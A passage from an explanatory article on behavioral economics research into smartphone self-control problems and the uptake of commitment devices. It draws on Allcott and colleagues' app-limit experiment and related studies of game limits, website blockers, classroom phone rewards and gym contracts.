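In the appendix to the study, Allcott and colleagues use this price to estimate γ̃, the temptation that people expect. A price of $4.20 for a 20-day period is 21 cents a day, and the limits were cutting use by about 22 minutes a day at the time. In the model, the first minute beyond a person's ideal does almost no harm, while the last does harm worth γ̃ per hour. Avoiding the average minute is therefore worth half of γ̃ per hour, which gives a γ̃ of $1.13.

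This calculation assumes that people foresaw the full 22 minutes, but the limit group's predictions of their own use were only 10.5 minutes a day lower than those of people without limits. With that figure, the same price would imply a γ̃ of about $2.40. The calculation also leaves out any strain of resisting temptation that the limits spare people.

The bonus provides a check that does not depend on limits. People who see no self-control problem in themselves should value the bonus at less than they expect to earn from it, because earning it means giving up screen time they enjoy. People who want to cut down anyway get a further benefit from the bonus, because it will give them a reason to stop when they are using their phones.

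Before the draw for the bonus, participants filled in a price list that offered them either the bonus or a fixed payment of between $0 and $150. On average, they expected to use the six apps for 2.5 hours a day without the bonus and 1.6 hours with it. Because the benchmark rounded each person's use up, this reduction would have earned them about $3 a day. They would also lose 0.9 hours of use, none of it worth more than $2.50 an hour to them in the moment, or they would have kept it. On average, the lost use would be worth about half that rate. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a person with no self-control problem would value the bonus at $1.94 a day after subtracting this loss.

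Participants actually valued the bonus at $3.20 a day, or $64 in total. The extra $1.26 a day is the value they placed on using the apps less. Dividing this by the daily reduction in use, just under an hour, gives a γ̃ of $1.34 per hour. About a quarter of participants said they wanted an incentive to use their phone less, even if it meant a smaller payment, and they valued the bonus more than the others did.

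If all these measures capture the same thing, people who score high on one should also score high on the others. They do, but often only weakly. Limit tightness has a correlation of 0.47 with the extra value people placed on the bonus, perhaps partly because heavy users have more time to cut. The price for keeping the limits has a correlation of 0.20 with limit tightness and only 0.12 with the extra value of the bonus. The averages are therefore more reliable than any one person's answers.

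### How well people predicted their own use

The experiment also tested how accurately people predicted their own app use. In each of the last three surveys, Allcott and colleagues showed participants their average use of the six apps over the previous three weeks and asked them to predict their use in the weeks ahead. Participants could earn $1 or $5 if a prediction came within 15 minutes of their actual use.

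People with neither limits nor a bonus underestimated their use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent. They did so in every period, even though their use was fairly steady and they had just seen the latest figure. In the model, this gap reflects partial naivete.

Individual predictions were much less accurate than the average suggests. Participants with the $1 reward were off by about 35 minutes a day, and the $5 reward reduced that error by only about 2 minutes. Random mistakes should cancel out across a group, so they cannot explain why people guessed too low on average, but other kinds of optimism could, such as expecting to be busier next month. But seeing their recent use may have made people's predictions more accurate than their everyday ones, in which case 6.1 minutes understates how naive they usually are.

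### From 22 minutes to 48

The study's main estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the time people spend on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day, which is more than twice the reduction from the limits. The difference comes from a model of habit whose parameters are based mostly on data from the bonus.

The bonus shows how strongly people respond to a price. At $2.50 an hour, it cut use by 55.9 minutes a day, so cutting use by a full hour would take about $2.68. The limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else, then temptation had been raising use by 24.3 minutes, and its strength is

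γ = 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 per hour

A tax of $1.09 an hour on the six apps would reduce people's use to the amount they would choose in advance. By the same conversion, the 6.1-minute prediction error equals about $0.27 an hour of temptation that people failed to foresee, a quarter of the total. The temptation they did foresee, γ̃, is therefore about $0.82 an hour.

Habit then magnifies the effect of temptation. In the three weeks after the bonus ended, people who had received it still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks for 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues explain this with a stock of past use, s, which raises current use, x. From one three-week period to the next, the stock changes according to

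sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

where ρ (rho) is the share that carries over. From the way the effect of the bonus faded, they estimate that ρ is about 0.30 and that each minute in the stock adds about 1.15 minutes of use.

If someone cuts their use by one minute a day and keeps it up, their stock eventually falls by ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43 minutes, which reduces their use by a further 1.15 × 0.43 = 0.49 minutes. That reduction shrinks the stock again, which cuts use by another 0.24 minutes, and so on. The total reduction is 1/(1 − 0.49), or nearly 2 minutes. Removing temptation permanently would therefore reduce use by almost twice the 24.3 minutes that the limits saved at first, or 48 minutes out of a baseline of 153. Sampling error alone gives a range of 34 to 75 minutes.

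The experiment measured a reduction of 22 minutes. The 48-minute reduction is a projection from the model, and will remain one until someone follows people with limits for longer. The projection also conflicts with the data. If habits fade as people cut back, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that habit may respond differently to prices and to limits, or that people's motivation to use limits faded faster than their habits did.

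Participants also seem to have known about habit formation while barely acting on it. They correctly predicted that the effect of the bonus would outlast the payments. Yet before the bonus began, their cut in use was only 12 percent as large as the model predicts for people who plan fully for their habits. The main estimate assumes that people ignore habit when deciding how long to spend on an app. Under that assumption, naivete affects whether people want limits but not how much they use their phones.

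### The assumption that limits remove all temptation

Allcott and colleagues call their main estimate conservative, because limits that people can extend probably remove only part of the temptation. If so, the full temptation must be greater than $1.09. To estimate the share removed, the researchers used a survey question about how much less people would ideally have used their phones. The answer averaged 15 percent among people without limits and 9.5 percent among people with them, which suggests that limits removed about 38 percent of the temptation.

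The table shows how the results change with this assumption and the source of the estimate. Each figure based on a price list includes the $0.27 of temptation that people did not foresee.

| Basis of the estimate | Temptation (γ), per hour | Use caused by self-control problems, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of limits, if they remove all temptation (main estimate) | $1.09 | 48 |
| Price for keeping the limits, same assumption | $1.41 | 62 |
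| Valuation of the bonus | $1.61 | 71 |
| Effect of limits, if they remove about 38 percent | $2.82 | 123 |
| Price for keeping the limits, if they remove about 38 percent | $0.98 | 43 |

The 123-minute figure is hard to believe. It implies that people choosing in advance would spend only half an hour a day on the six apps, but the average participant wanted to cut time on Facebook, the app they most wanted to reduce, by 22 percent. The main estimate could also be too high, because a limit can stop people on days when they have good reasons to use an app for longer, and the model counts those lost minutes as temptation removed.

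In the model, with γ at $1.09, temptation also costs the average participant $4.62 over three weeks. Allcott and colleagues point out that this is close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the limits, but the model implies that the two figures should differ. The loss grows with the square of temptation, so people who foresee three-quarters of their temptation should expect only nine-sixteenths of the loss, or about $2.60. People may be willing to give up $4.20 because they expect more temptation than the minutes suggest, or because they value relief from having to resist. Careless answers may also have raised the figure, because ticking rows at random on a list that runs from $20 to minus $1 produces a high average.

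In a policy brief of June 2026, Allcott and colleagues scale the loss up to about $20.3 billion a year for 254 million American social media users. They add that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot of value from it.

### Differences between people

Participants vary widely around the averages. According to the brief, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants, more than an hour for 32 percent, and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Because of this variation, Allcott and colleagues argue that tools people can choose for themselves may suit the problem better than uniform restrictions.

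The researchers found that use fell more among people who set tighter limits, and they inferred these individual figures for temptation from how tight each person's limits were. Someone who set no binding limit therefore appears to face little temptation. That is accurate for a user who is content with their screen time, but it underestimates the temptation of a fully naive user who expects to stop scrolling at eleven and continues until two in the morning. The spread in the figures thus partly reflects differences in self-awareness, and the group with the smallest estimated problems may include some people with large ones.

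### How far the results carry over

The participants were volunteers, and two-thirds of them had a college degree, compared with 30 percent of American adults. Giving more weight to groups underrepresented by age, sex, race, education and income raises the 48 minutes to 52, but it cannot correct for the participants' willingness to let researchers track their phones for three months. Just before the treatments began, the researchers warned people that dropping out later could "really damage the entire study" and asked them to leave then or commit to finishing. Those who stayed may have been unusually ready to follow suggestions, including the suggestion to set limits.

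The experiment also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, and 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use, but it does not seem to have inflated their self-control problems. Participants recalled wanting to cut their use in 2019 by about 5 percentage points more than they wanted to in 2020. The effect of the limits was also fairly stable as the pandemic developed.

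In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues note that short-form video has grown dramatically since the study and may be among the most engaging features of social media. The estimates may therefore be out of date for a product like the Shorts feed. The study also included nobody under 18. The main effects were similar for participants under 30, whose average age was 24, but the researchers suspect that adolescents may be less aware of their self-control problems and may show little demand for limits.

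The guided set-up matters most when inferring self-control problems from uptake. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the limits without it would have had a smaller effect. At baseline, only 5 percent of the sample used any app to limit their phone use. In 2022, they left open why this figure was so low, but suggested that their setting or their volunteers might overstate demand, that commercial tools might be too expensive, too easy to evade or too little known, or that the lost time might not be worth much to people.

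The 2026 brief puts more weight on how companies present the tools. Most major platforms and devices now offer limits, but few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus. The brief suggests that policymakers could require regular prompts to set a limit, or default limits that users can change or switch off. If a few survey screens can get most people to set a binding limit, the lack of one on an ordinary phone is weak evidence that its owner expects no temptation.

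## How many people use limits in other studies and on ordinary phones

In the Phone Dashboard experiment, 89 percent of the people who could set limits set at least one that would have cut their earlier use. When the researchers recruited their sample, only about 5 percent of people were using any app to limit their phone time. Uptake in other digital experiments mostly falls between these figures. Much of the spread comes from differences in how the experiments presented the limit, what it cost, how strict it was and what counted as using it.

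### Limits in an online game

Acland and Chow (2018), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, gave players of an online game tools for limiting their own play. About 25 percent of players used them. Among those players, the median user used them about 60 percent of the time, and the most committed quarter used them almost every time.

The players who used the tools had previously played longer and more often than those who didn't. We would expect this if heavy players know they have a self-control problem, but heavy players also have more sessions in which to try a new feature.

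Offering the tools shortened sessions by 2.8 percent and made them 6.1 percent less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5 percent more weeks. Multiplied together, these effects imply that total playing time fell by only about 4 percent. The averages include the three-quarters of players who never used the tools, so the effect on actual users was probably much larger. Acland and Chow suggest that the limits made the game more rewarding, which would explain why people stayed longer. An earlier report on the trial, *Demand for Commitment in Online Gaming*, notes that the trial had a very large pool of players but recorded only their gameplay. The researchers therefore couldn't see what people did with the time they saved.

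Chow had already run a smaller experiment for a doctoral dissertation, *Do Online Game Players Overplay?*. The experiment followed 105 undergraduates for three and a half months and gave some of them software that could limit their playing time. In the first four weeks, 79 percent of the students with the software used it voluntarily. That share eventually fell to about 5 percent, and at the end only 10.4 percent would pay anything for the software.

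The students with the software played an estimated 66 percent less than the others, mainly because heavy players cut back. Chow treats this as suggestive evidence, since a few heavy players can change the average a lot in such a small sample. The difference also lasted after most students had stopped using the software, so active limits cannot explain all of it. Some students may have dropped the tool because they no longer needed it. On average, they had overestimated how much they would play, whereas participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment underestimated their app use.

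The dissertation also reports a second experiment, apparently the trial that Acland and Chow later published. Between 12 and 35 percent of players wanted the limits, depending on how much they had to use them to be counted as wanting them.

### A website blocker for online workers

In *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity*, Marotta and Acquisti (2017) studied 455 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them installed the website blocker Freedom on a laptop and an iPhone. After two weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of about 150. One group had to let Freedom block Facebook and YouTube for six hours each weekday. Another could choose what to block and when, or block nothing. In the third group, Freedom never blocked anything, so the researchers could separate the effect of blocking from the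 effect of having a productivity app.

About 70 percent of the people with a free choice used Freedom at least once, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a day. Only about one in ten of these users, or roughly 7 percent of the whole group, scheduled a repeating block. Facebook was by far their most common target.

People under the fixed policy completed about eight more tasks an hour than the comparison group and earned about $0.80 an hour more. They also made fewer mistakes in a proofreading test. The free-choice group showed no significant improvement on any of these measures. Marotta and Acquisti suspect that people in this group tried to commit themselves and failed. In comments at the end, some said they could not decide which sites to block, or had kept the blocks short to avoid losing their favorite sites for too long.

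The contrast between the two groups is uncertain. In the second week of blocking, the estimated rise in total hourly earnings was about 24 percent under the fixed policy and 22 percent with a free choice, but the free-choice estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The paper is also a preliminary draft. Ek and Samahita (2022) cite a 2018 version in *Pessimism and Overcommitment* and write that only a minority of the free-choice group used the app. The two versions may count use differently.

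Some people also had good reason to leave the blocker off. The fixed policy raised hourly earnings less for people who were heavily involved with technology and social media. Marotta and Acquisti think blocking may have been counterproductive for them.

### A classroom app that rewards students

*From Distraction to Dedication* (Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell 2023) studies Pocket Points, an app that gives students a reason besides self-control to put their phones away. Students earn points for every minute they keep their phones locked in a university building, and they exchange the points for discounts at shops. They can also commit to a period of at least ten minutes and receive a larger bonus if they last the whole time. Unlocking the phone ends the session, and the only penalty is in points, so the restriction is soft.

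In the fall of 2017, 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University joined the study without knowing which app it concerned. The researchers asked 497 of them to download Pocket Points and told them they could delete it immediately. Of those students, 265 (53 percent) used it at least once that semester. The request raised use by about 25 percentage points, so roughly 28 percent of the other students used the app without being asked. Regular use was less common, and among students who completed the final survey, the request raised the share using the app more than once a week by only 13 points.

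Among the students whom the researchers asked to download the app, about 53 percent of those who said their phones distracted them used it, compared with 54 percent of those who didn't say so. This suggests that knowing their phones distracted them was not people's main reason for using the app. Impatient students were less likely to use it than others, at roughly 42 percent compared with 55 percent. The sign-up survey classified only 34 of the students asked to download the app as present-biased, and 14 of those 34 used it. That group is too small to show whether present bias affects demand.

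Past use was a much better predictor. About 68 percent of students who had used Pocket Points before used it again, and 43 percent of the others used it for the first time. Women and students taking more credits also used it more. Students with more lectures can earn more points, so at least some of the demand may have been for the discounts.

Aksoy and colleagues estimated the app's effect by comparing all the students they had asked to download it with all those they hadn't, whether or not they used it. This avoids comparing motivated users with unmotivated non-users. Students who were asked reported being 0.13 standard deviations less distracted by their phones in class. Among students who answered the survey, the request had raised app use by 31 percentage points, so the implied effect of using the app is a reduction of 0.13/0.31, or about 0.42 standard deviations. This assumes that the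 request affected distraction only by getting more students to use the app.

Students asked to use the app also spent less time studying on campus. In a later version of the paper, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) describe the improvement in grades as statistically insignificant.

### Why uptake varies so much

The table compares these experiments with Phone Dashboard. Each effect is the difference between everyone who had access to the commitment device, whether or not they used it, and people who did not have access.

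| Experiment | People | Device | Uptake | Effect of access or encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | 1,933 American Android users | Daily app limits, which most people could extend after a delay | 89% set a binding limit at some point | 16% less time on six apps |
| *Do Online Game Players Overplay?* | 105 undergraduates | Software to limit playing time | 79% in the first four weeks, later about 5% | 66% less play (suggestive) |
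| Acland and Chow | Players of one online game | Voluntary limits on play | About 25% | Shorter and fewer sessions, but more weeks of play |
| Marotta and Acquisti | 455 online workers, 152 with a free choice | Website blocker, with sites and times chosen by the user | About 70% at least once | No significant change in earnings |
| Aksoy and colleagues | 1,000 undergraduates, 497 encouraged | Phone lock with rewards, which users could end at any time | 53% at least once | Less distraction in class |

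The table's figures of 79, 70 and 53 percent count people who tried a device once or in the first few weeks. Lasting use was much lower. Between 5 and 7 percent of people were still using a device at the end of Chow's experiment or scheduled repeated blocks with Freedom. Similarly, about 5 percent of people already had a limiting app when researchers recruited for the Phone Dashboard study.

Phone Dashboard is the exception, since 78 percent of people still had a binding limit in the final weeks. One likely reason is that its limits stayed in force until the user changed them, so keeping them took little effort. With Freedom, people who hadn't scheduled repeated blocks had to start a new one each time, and Pocket Points required students to open the app and lock their phones before every class. A tempted or forgetful person could therefore go without a block or leave their phone unlocked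 by doing nothing.

Guidance probably mattered as well. The Phone Dashboard surveys led participants through setting their limits, so they did not have to work out alone what to restrict. Some of the workers using Freedom could not decide what to restrict.

Price and strictness can reduce uptake. In Ek and Samahita's experiment, 40 percent of people would pay something to remove tempting videos from a work task. Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) write that people tend to avoid hard commitments because they are inflexible. They give the example of a savings account that locked customers' money away, which only 28 percent of the customers offered it accepted. But strictness cannot explain all the differences in the table. Phone Dashboard's limits, which most people could extend only after a delay or not at all, had higher uptake than Pocket Points, which students could leave at any time.

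The participants were also unusual in ways that affect uptake. Online workers lose money when they get distracted, so unlike someone scrolling in bed, they have a financial reason to try a blocker. Participants also had to install Freedom on two devices before joining the study, which would have put off people who disliked the idea of using a blocker. By contrast, Acland and Chow's lower figure comes from players of an actual game, many of whom may not have wanted to play less.

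### What happens on ordinary phones

Many people want to use their phones less, but few use a limit on an ordinary phone. In the baseline survey for the Phone Dashboard study, more than half of participants felt that they used their phones too much, and about 40 percent wanted to reduce their use by more than 20 percent. Nearly a quarter expressed interest in setting time limits on their apps, but only 5 percent had a limiting app at recruitment.

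People can try to cut down without using a commitment device. Aksoy and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which 47 percent of American smartphone owners had tried to limit their phone use, but only 30 percent had succeeded. Moving an app off the home screen or deciding to put the phone away at ten would not appear in any count of limits.

Restrictions can spread outside an experiment. About 42 percent of the students had used Pocket Points before the study began, when local shops were already offering discounts for points. Only 5 percent of Phone Dashboard recruits had a limiting app, though the two groups differ in many ways. Many people will evidently restrict themselves if they get a reward for it, but the reward makes the restriction's popularity weaker evidence that they expect temptation.

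The number of limits in force on a platform is also hard to interpret when the company sets some of them. TikTok, for example, applies a 60-minute daily limit to teenagers by default. A teenager who lowers the limit to 30 minutes or turns it off has made a choice, but one who leaves it at 60 may not have. A platform's figures would therefore be most informative if they separated limits that users created or tightened from those they left alone.

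People may also respond differently to a limit they chose themselves. ScienceAlert describes a 2026 study by Sachdeva and colleagues in which 149 volunteers took part in a 35-day experiment on reducing phone use. Use fell further on average among the 55 who chose their own reduction goals, perhaps because of the act of choosing or because they picked goals that suited them. Limits that a company or government sets for everyone may therefore not have the same effect as limits people choose.

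Companies have the data to settle some of these questions. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues write that platforms collect extensive records of user behavior, and call for giving independent researchers access to them under privacy protections. Researchers could use such records to find out how many people set a limit with and without a prompt, and how long each group kept it.

Regulators and courts are examining the products that the limits are supposed to restrain. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. According to the brief, this was the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial. If courts and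 regulators treat the design itself as the problem, offering a timer in the settings menu may not be a sufficient defense.

### Why people who regret their use may set no limit

Some people set no limit because they don't expect to need one. Ek and Samahita tested this by comparing what people would pay to avoid a temptation with what the temptation then cost them. American participants had 15 minutes to transcribe rows of blurry Greek letters, at 50 cents per correct row. The first round had no distractions. In the second, YouTube videos from categories each person liked played automatically in a pop-up before every row and appeared as thumbnails below it.

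Before the second round, participants could offer up to a dollar to have the videos removed. A higher offer raised the chance of removal, but never above one half, so 94 percent of participants still faced the videos, including many who had offered to pay. This let the researchers see how much each person's work suffered.

Among those who faced the videos, 48 percent had offered less than the earnings they went on to lose, and 19 percent had offered more. Total losses from offering too little were nearly five times as large as those from offering too much. In the published version, Ek and Samahita (2023) conclude that random error in people's offers cannot explain this imbalance.

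These comparisons leave out the strain of resisting the videos. When the researchers counted both lost earnings and that strain, 24 percent of people had offered too little and 17 percent too much, a much smaller gap. The task was also new to participants, while most people have had years to learn how they behave with their phones. Still, the experiment supports the idea that unawareness lowers the demand for limits. Ek and Samahita note that several papers, including Acland and Chow's and a 2021 study by Hoong, recommend increasing uptake. They warn that this could harm people who pay for a commitment they don't need.

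Other people know that they have a problem but doubt that the tools will help. Most built-in tools, including Apple's Screen Time and Google's Digital Wellbeing, let users override a limit immediately. Someone who expects to override the limit every evening gains little by setting it, however strong the temptation. Stricter tools can also put people off, and Allcott and colleagues warn that people may abandon a tool if it locks them into choices they regret.

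Apps such as One Sec, ScreenZen and Unpluq are meant to avoid both problems by adding a short pause before a distracting app opens. But users have to find and install them, and someone who has only tried the phone's own timer may conclude that limits don't work.

A person may want to use an app less but not want to do so alone. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Bursztyn and co-authors (2025) on the value that people place on social media. By the usual measure, which holds everyone else's use fixed, the platforms made their users better off. But people who are not on a popular platform can be worse off because it exists, since they miss what their friends are doing there. When Bursztyn and co-authors included this harm to non-users, the overall value turned negative. Users can therefore be trapped, because each has good reason to stay even if they would prefer the platform not to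 exist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student would be $10 a month better off if nobody at their college used a certain app, but $50 a month worse off if they alone quit, because they would miss plans and conversations. The student may sincerely wish the app did not exist and still refuse a free limit that would keep them off it. Their preferences are the same in the morning and the evening, so refusing the limit is not a sign of naivete, nor is their regret evidence of present bias.

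An individual limit cannot solve this problem because it leaves everyone else on the app. An arrangement that takes effect only if enough people join helps. One example is Wait Until 8th, an American pledge by parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, which becomes active once at least ten families from the same grade and school sign. According to the 2026 brief, the pledge has attracted more than 145,000 families.

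The trap and self-control problems can also reinforce each other. If temptation keeps one student on the app longer, their friends miss more by staying off it, so they have more reason to use it too. Allcott and colleagues say their model leaves out this interaction.

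## Other reasons people accept restrictions

People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a restriction without expecting any temptation. If this happens often, high uptake in an experiment is poor evidence of present bias. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, looked for this mistake by offering the same people both contracts to do more of an activity and contracts to do less of it.

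### Contracts to exercise more and to exercise less

The participants were 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. In an online survey, they chose between a sure $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they visited the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Most also faced the same choice with minimums of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional $80 adds only pressure to exercise and can never leave anyone richer than the sure $80, so a person with no self-control problem has no reason to prefer it.

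On another page of the survey, participants chose between a sure $80 and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym 11 times or fewer. A few people might want this contract, perhaps because they go to the gym to avoid work. But nobody has a self-control reason to want both this contract and the one that requires at least 12 visits. Indifference can't explain taking both either. Someone certain to go 15 times loses nothing by agreeing to go at least 12 times, but would lose $80 by agreeing to go no more than 11.

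Carrera and colleagues report that 64 percent of participants accepted a contract to go more when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12 and 32 percent when it was 16. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted the contracts to go less. Nearly half of those who agreed to go more also agreed to go less at the same threshold, and people who accepted one kind of contract were significantly more likely to accept the other.

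The researchers checked several other explanations for why people accepted the "fewer" contracts. Participants who expected to visit often were more confident of meeting the "more" target and less confident of meeting the "fewer" target, so they had not misread one contract as the other. Removing everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check lowered uptake of the "fewer" contracts only from 31 to 30 percent. People who expected to exceed the "fewer" limit by two or four visits accepted the contract almost as often as everyone else, so its uptake was not limited to people who would have stayed under the limit anyway.

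The design may have encouraged careless answers, since people may think harder about a decision they expect to live with. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision for each participant and set the odds so that a choice about these contracts almost never counted. Participants knew only that smaller payments were more likely to be drawn.

Brodeur reran the analysis behind *Who Chooses Commitment?* in 2024 and confirmed the main results. This guards against calculation errors, but only a new experiment could show whether other people would choose the same way.

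### Uptake and awareness

In the gym experiment, making people more aware of their self-control problem lowered uptake of the contracts to go more. If people accepted these contracts because they foresaw the problem, uptake should have risen. Before the survey, a random half of participants saw a graph of their past visits. In the last two of the study's three waves, these participants also estimated their weekly average from the graph and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by one visit a week. This combined treatment lowered uptake by 8 percentage points and, in the estimated model, raised the share of their present bias that people foresaw from 30 to 49 percent. The graph alone, used in the first wave, changed neither beliefs nor uptake.

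The penalty can explain this result. A member who thinks they have a 90 percent chance of making 12 visits expects the contract to cost them $8 on average in lost payments. If they learn that their chance is really 70 percent, the expected cost rises to $24. The contract may also motivate them more than they thought, but that benefit doesn't necessarily grow as fast as the cost.

Unlike a contract with penalties, a screen-time limit closes the app when time runs out and doesn't fine the user. Greater awareness should make the limit more attractive, as in Allcott and colleagues' model. The drop in uptake at the gym is therefore a reason for caution about contracts with penalties, but it may not apply to app limits.

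Uptake also poorly predicted present bias, since people who accepted the contracts had only slightly more of it than others. In the third wave, Carrera and colleagues gave some participants the 12-visit contract whether or not they had asked for it. The contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who hadn't.

According to the estimated model, the contracts made people exercise more but left them worse off. Judged by what they wanted in advance, people who accepted a contract lost an average of $7.91 with the 8-visit contract, $18.69 with the 12-visit contract and $10.51 with the 16-visit contract. About a third of those who wanted and received the 12-visit contract missed the target and got nothing. The model also predicts that people put off their visits and then crowd them into the last days, when some visits are more trouble than they are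 worth.

Whoever runs the scheme keeps the forfeited money, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. Taking that into account, Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts produced a modest overall gain. But paying every member $1.90 per visit would have raised attendance by as much and produced a far larger gain, because it would have spread the extra visits more evenly across people and days.

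### How errors create demand

Carrera and colleagues attribute part of the uptake to noisy valuation, meaning that people misjudge what a contract is worth to them. Such mistakes raise overall uptake when few people have good reason to accept, because far more people can wrongly accept than wrongly refuse. For example, if 5 percent of people want an option, and both those who want it and those who don't choose wrongly 10 percent of the time, 14 percent will choose it.

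Errors can also produce the overlap between the two kinds of contract, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a contract to go more would leave everyone $5 worse off, because it removes their freedom to skip the gym when they are ill or busy. Half of the people judge this correctly and refuse. The other half misjudge the value by −$30, −$10, +$10 or +$30, with equal probability. To them the contract seems worth −$35, −$15, +$5 or +$25, so half of them accept it. So a quarter of all participants accept a contract that benefits nobody.

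Suppose that the contract to go less is just as bad and that people misjudge it independently of the first. Again, a quarter of participants accept, all from the careless half. Half of those who accept the first contract also accept the second, twice the rate among all participants, even though present bias plays no part in either choice.

In this example, the careless half's valuations still average −$5, which is correct. Errors cancel in an average of valuations but not in a count of acceptances, because someone who overvalues the contract by a few dollars is counted the same as someone who needs it.

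Errors in judging a restriction's value matter most when that value is close to zero, and a free app limit that the user can lift often does little good or harm. People therefore have little reason to think hard before setting one. But they can easily remove it once they discover the mistake, whereas gym members would be stuck with a contract for four weeks.

### Other motives for saying yes

A person can also value a restriction correctly and accept it for a reason unrelated to temptation. Some people like to say yes to offers, feel pressure to do so, or trust that a researcher would offer only something worthwhile. Carrera and colleagues treat this as a fixed bonus added to the value of any offer, which would also lead people to accept both contracts to do more of an activity and contracts to do less of it. Curiosity about a new tool would have a similar effect. It may explain why most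 of the students who received gaming software from Chow tried it but few kept using it.

The wish to look disciplined is harder to detect. A participant who wants to impress a researcher might agree to exercise more but has no reason to agree to exercise less, so the two-way test would miss this motive. In an experiment, Exley and Naecker (2017) found that observability increases the demand for commitment devices. Carrera and colleagues list the experiment's uptake as 41 to 65 percent. This motive probably also applies to screen-time limits, because many people feel they ought to use their phones less.

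Other people want a reminder. A user who loses track of time while watching videos might gladly stop at 30 minutes if told that 30 minutes had passed. They don't know how long they have been watching, but their preferences don't change between morning and evening. On an iPhone or in the YouTube app, such a user would set the same soft limit as someone who fears temptation. Offering both users a choice between a message and a hard limit would help tell them apart. Someone who wants only a reminder should choose the message, although a tempted person who values flexibility might choose it too.

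A restriction might also help people motivate themselves. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. The paper reports that their choices were a better fit for a model in which people maximise their motivation than for one in which they guard against failures of willpower. Participants who committed more often in the effort task also tended to do so in the waiting task (correlation 0.35). People can therefore have a stable tendency to commit even if they don't expect to give in to temptation.

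Researchers have seldom closely examined explanations other than present bias. Of the 33 studies of commitment device uptake that Carrera and colleagues found, 17 mention an alternative such as confusion or pressure, and only 8 discuss one in depth. Some alternatives apply only in certain settings, such as wanting to hide savings from relatives who might ask for them.

### Measuring demand with an incentive

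Researchers can ask how much a person would pay for an incentive to change and compare that amount with the money the person expects to earn from it, instead of counting how many people accept a restriction. Allcott and colleagues used a version of this method for their phone bonus.

Suppose a user could earn $1 for every evening next month that they put their phone away by ten o'clock. They predict that they would do so on 10 evenings without the payment and 14 with it, so they expect to earn $14. On the four extra evenings, they would give up screen time they enjoy. That time must be worth less than $1 an evening to them in the moment, or they wouldn't give it up, so assume it is worth 50 cents on average, or $2 in total. Someone who expected no self-control problem would value the offer at $14 − $2 = $12. If this user would pay $18 for it, the other $6 is what they would pay to change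 their own behavior, or $1.50 for each extra evening.

Carrera and colleagues call this excess the behavior change premium. For an increase in the payment from p to p + Δ, the premium per dollar of increase is

[w(p + Δ) − w(p)]/Δ − [a(p) + a(p + Δ)]/2

where w is the most the person would pay for the incentive and a is the number of times they expect to do the rewarded activity. The first part is the price they put on the increase. The second is what it would be worth to someone who agreed with their own later choices. In the example, p is 0 and Δ is $1, so the premium is 18 − (10 + 14)/2 = $6.

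Random mistakes distort the average value people place on the offer less than they distort uptake. One user might state a price of $25 and another $11, but people can err above or below the correct value, so their errors tend to cancel.

Comparing two positive payments also removes any flat bonus people attach to saying yes. Suppose the user would pay $5 extra for any offer from a researcher, which raises their price for the $1 payment from $18 to $23. At $2 an evening, they predict 18 evenings and would pay $45, including the $5 bonus. The difference between the two prices is $22, the same as it would be without the bonus. Subtracting $16, which is the extra $1 an evening times the average of 14 and 18 evenings, leaves a premium of $6, or $1.50 for each of the four additional evenings, as before.

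The gym data show why this correction is needed. For an incentive of $1 per visit, participants expected on average to make 12.92 visits and earn $12.92, but they valued the incentive at $18.30. Even people who expected the $1 to make no difference to their attendance valued it at more than they would earn, which a self-control motive cannot explain. Carrera and colleagues therefore preferred an estimate that leaves out the first dollar. It gives an average premium of $1.20 per dollar of incentive, or $1.78 for each extra visit. On this measure, people who expected no change in their behavior had a premium close to zero, as they should if the premium reflects a self-control motive.

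So gym members did, on average, expect to exercise less than they wanted to, but uptake of the contracts was a poor measure of this perceived self-control problem. Learning about their past overestimates raised the premium by $1.36, from an average of $0.66, but lowered uptake. A person's premium was also almost unrelated to whether they accepted a contract.

The method has weaknesses. Comparing two payments won't remove the wish to please a researcher if that wish grows with the size of the payment. Someone who exaggerates how much they will exercise makes their premium look too small. The measure is also noisy for individuals. About a third of the valuations at the gym were negative, which taken literally would mean that people wanted to exercise less. The measure is useful for estimating how common or severe a problem is in a group, but much less useful for deciding which users have it.

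### The reply from the phone study

Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes and a wish to please researchers can lead people to accept restrictions, but give three reasons why these are less of a problem in their own experiment.

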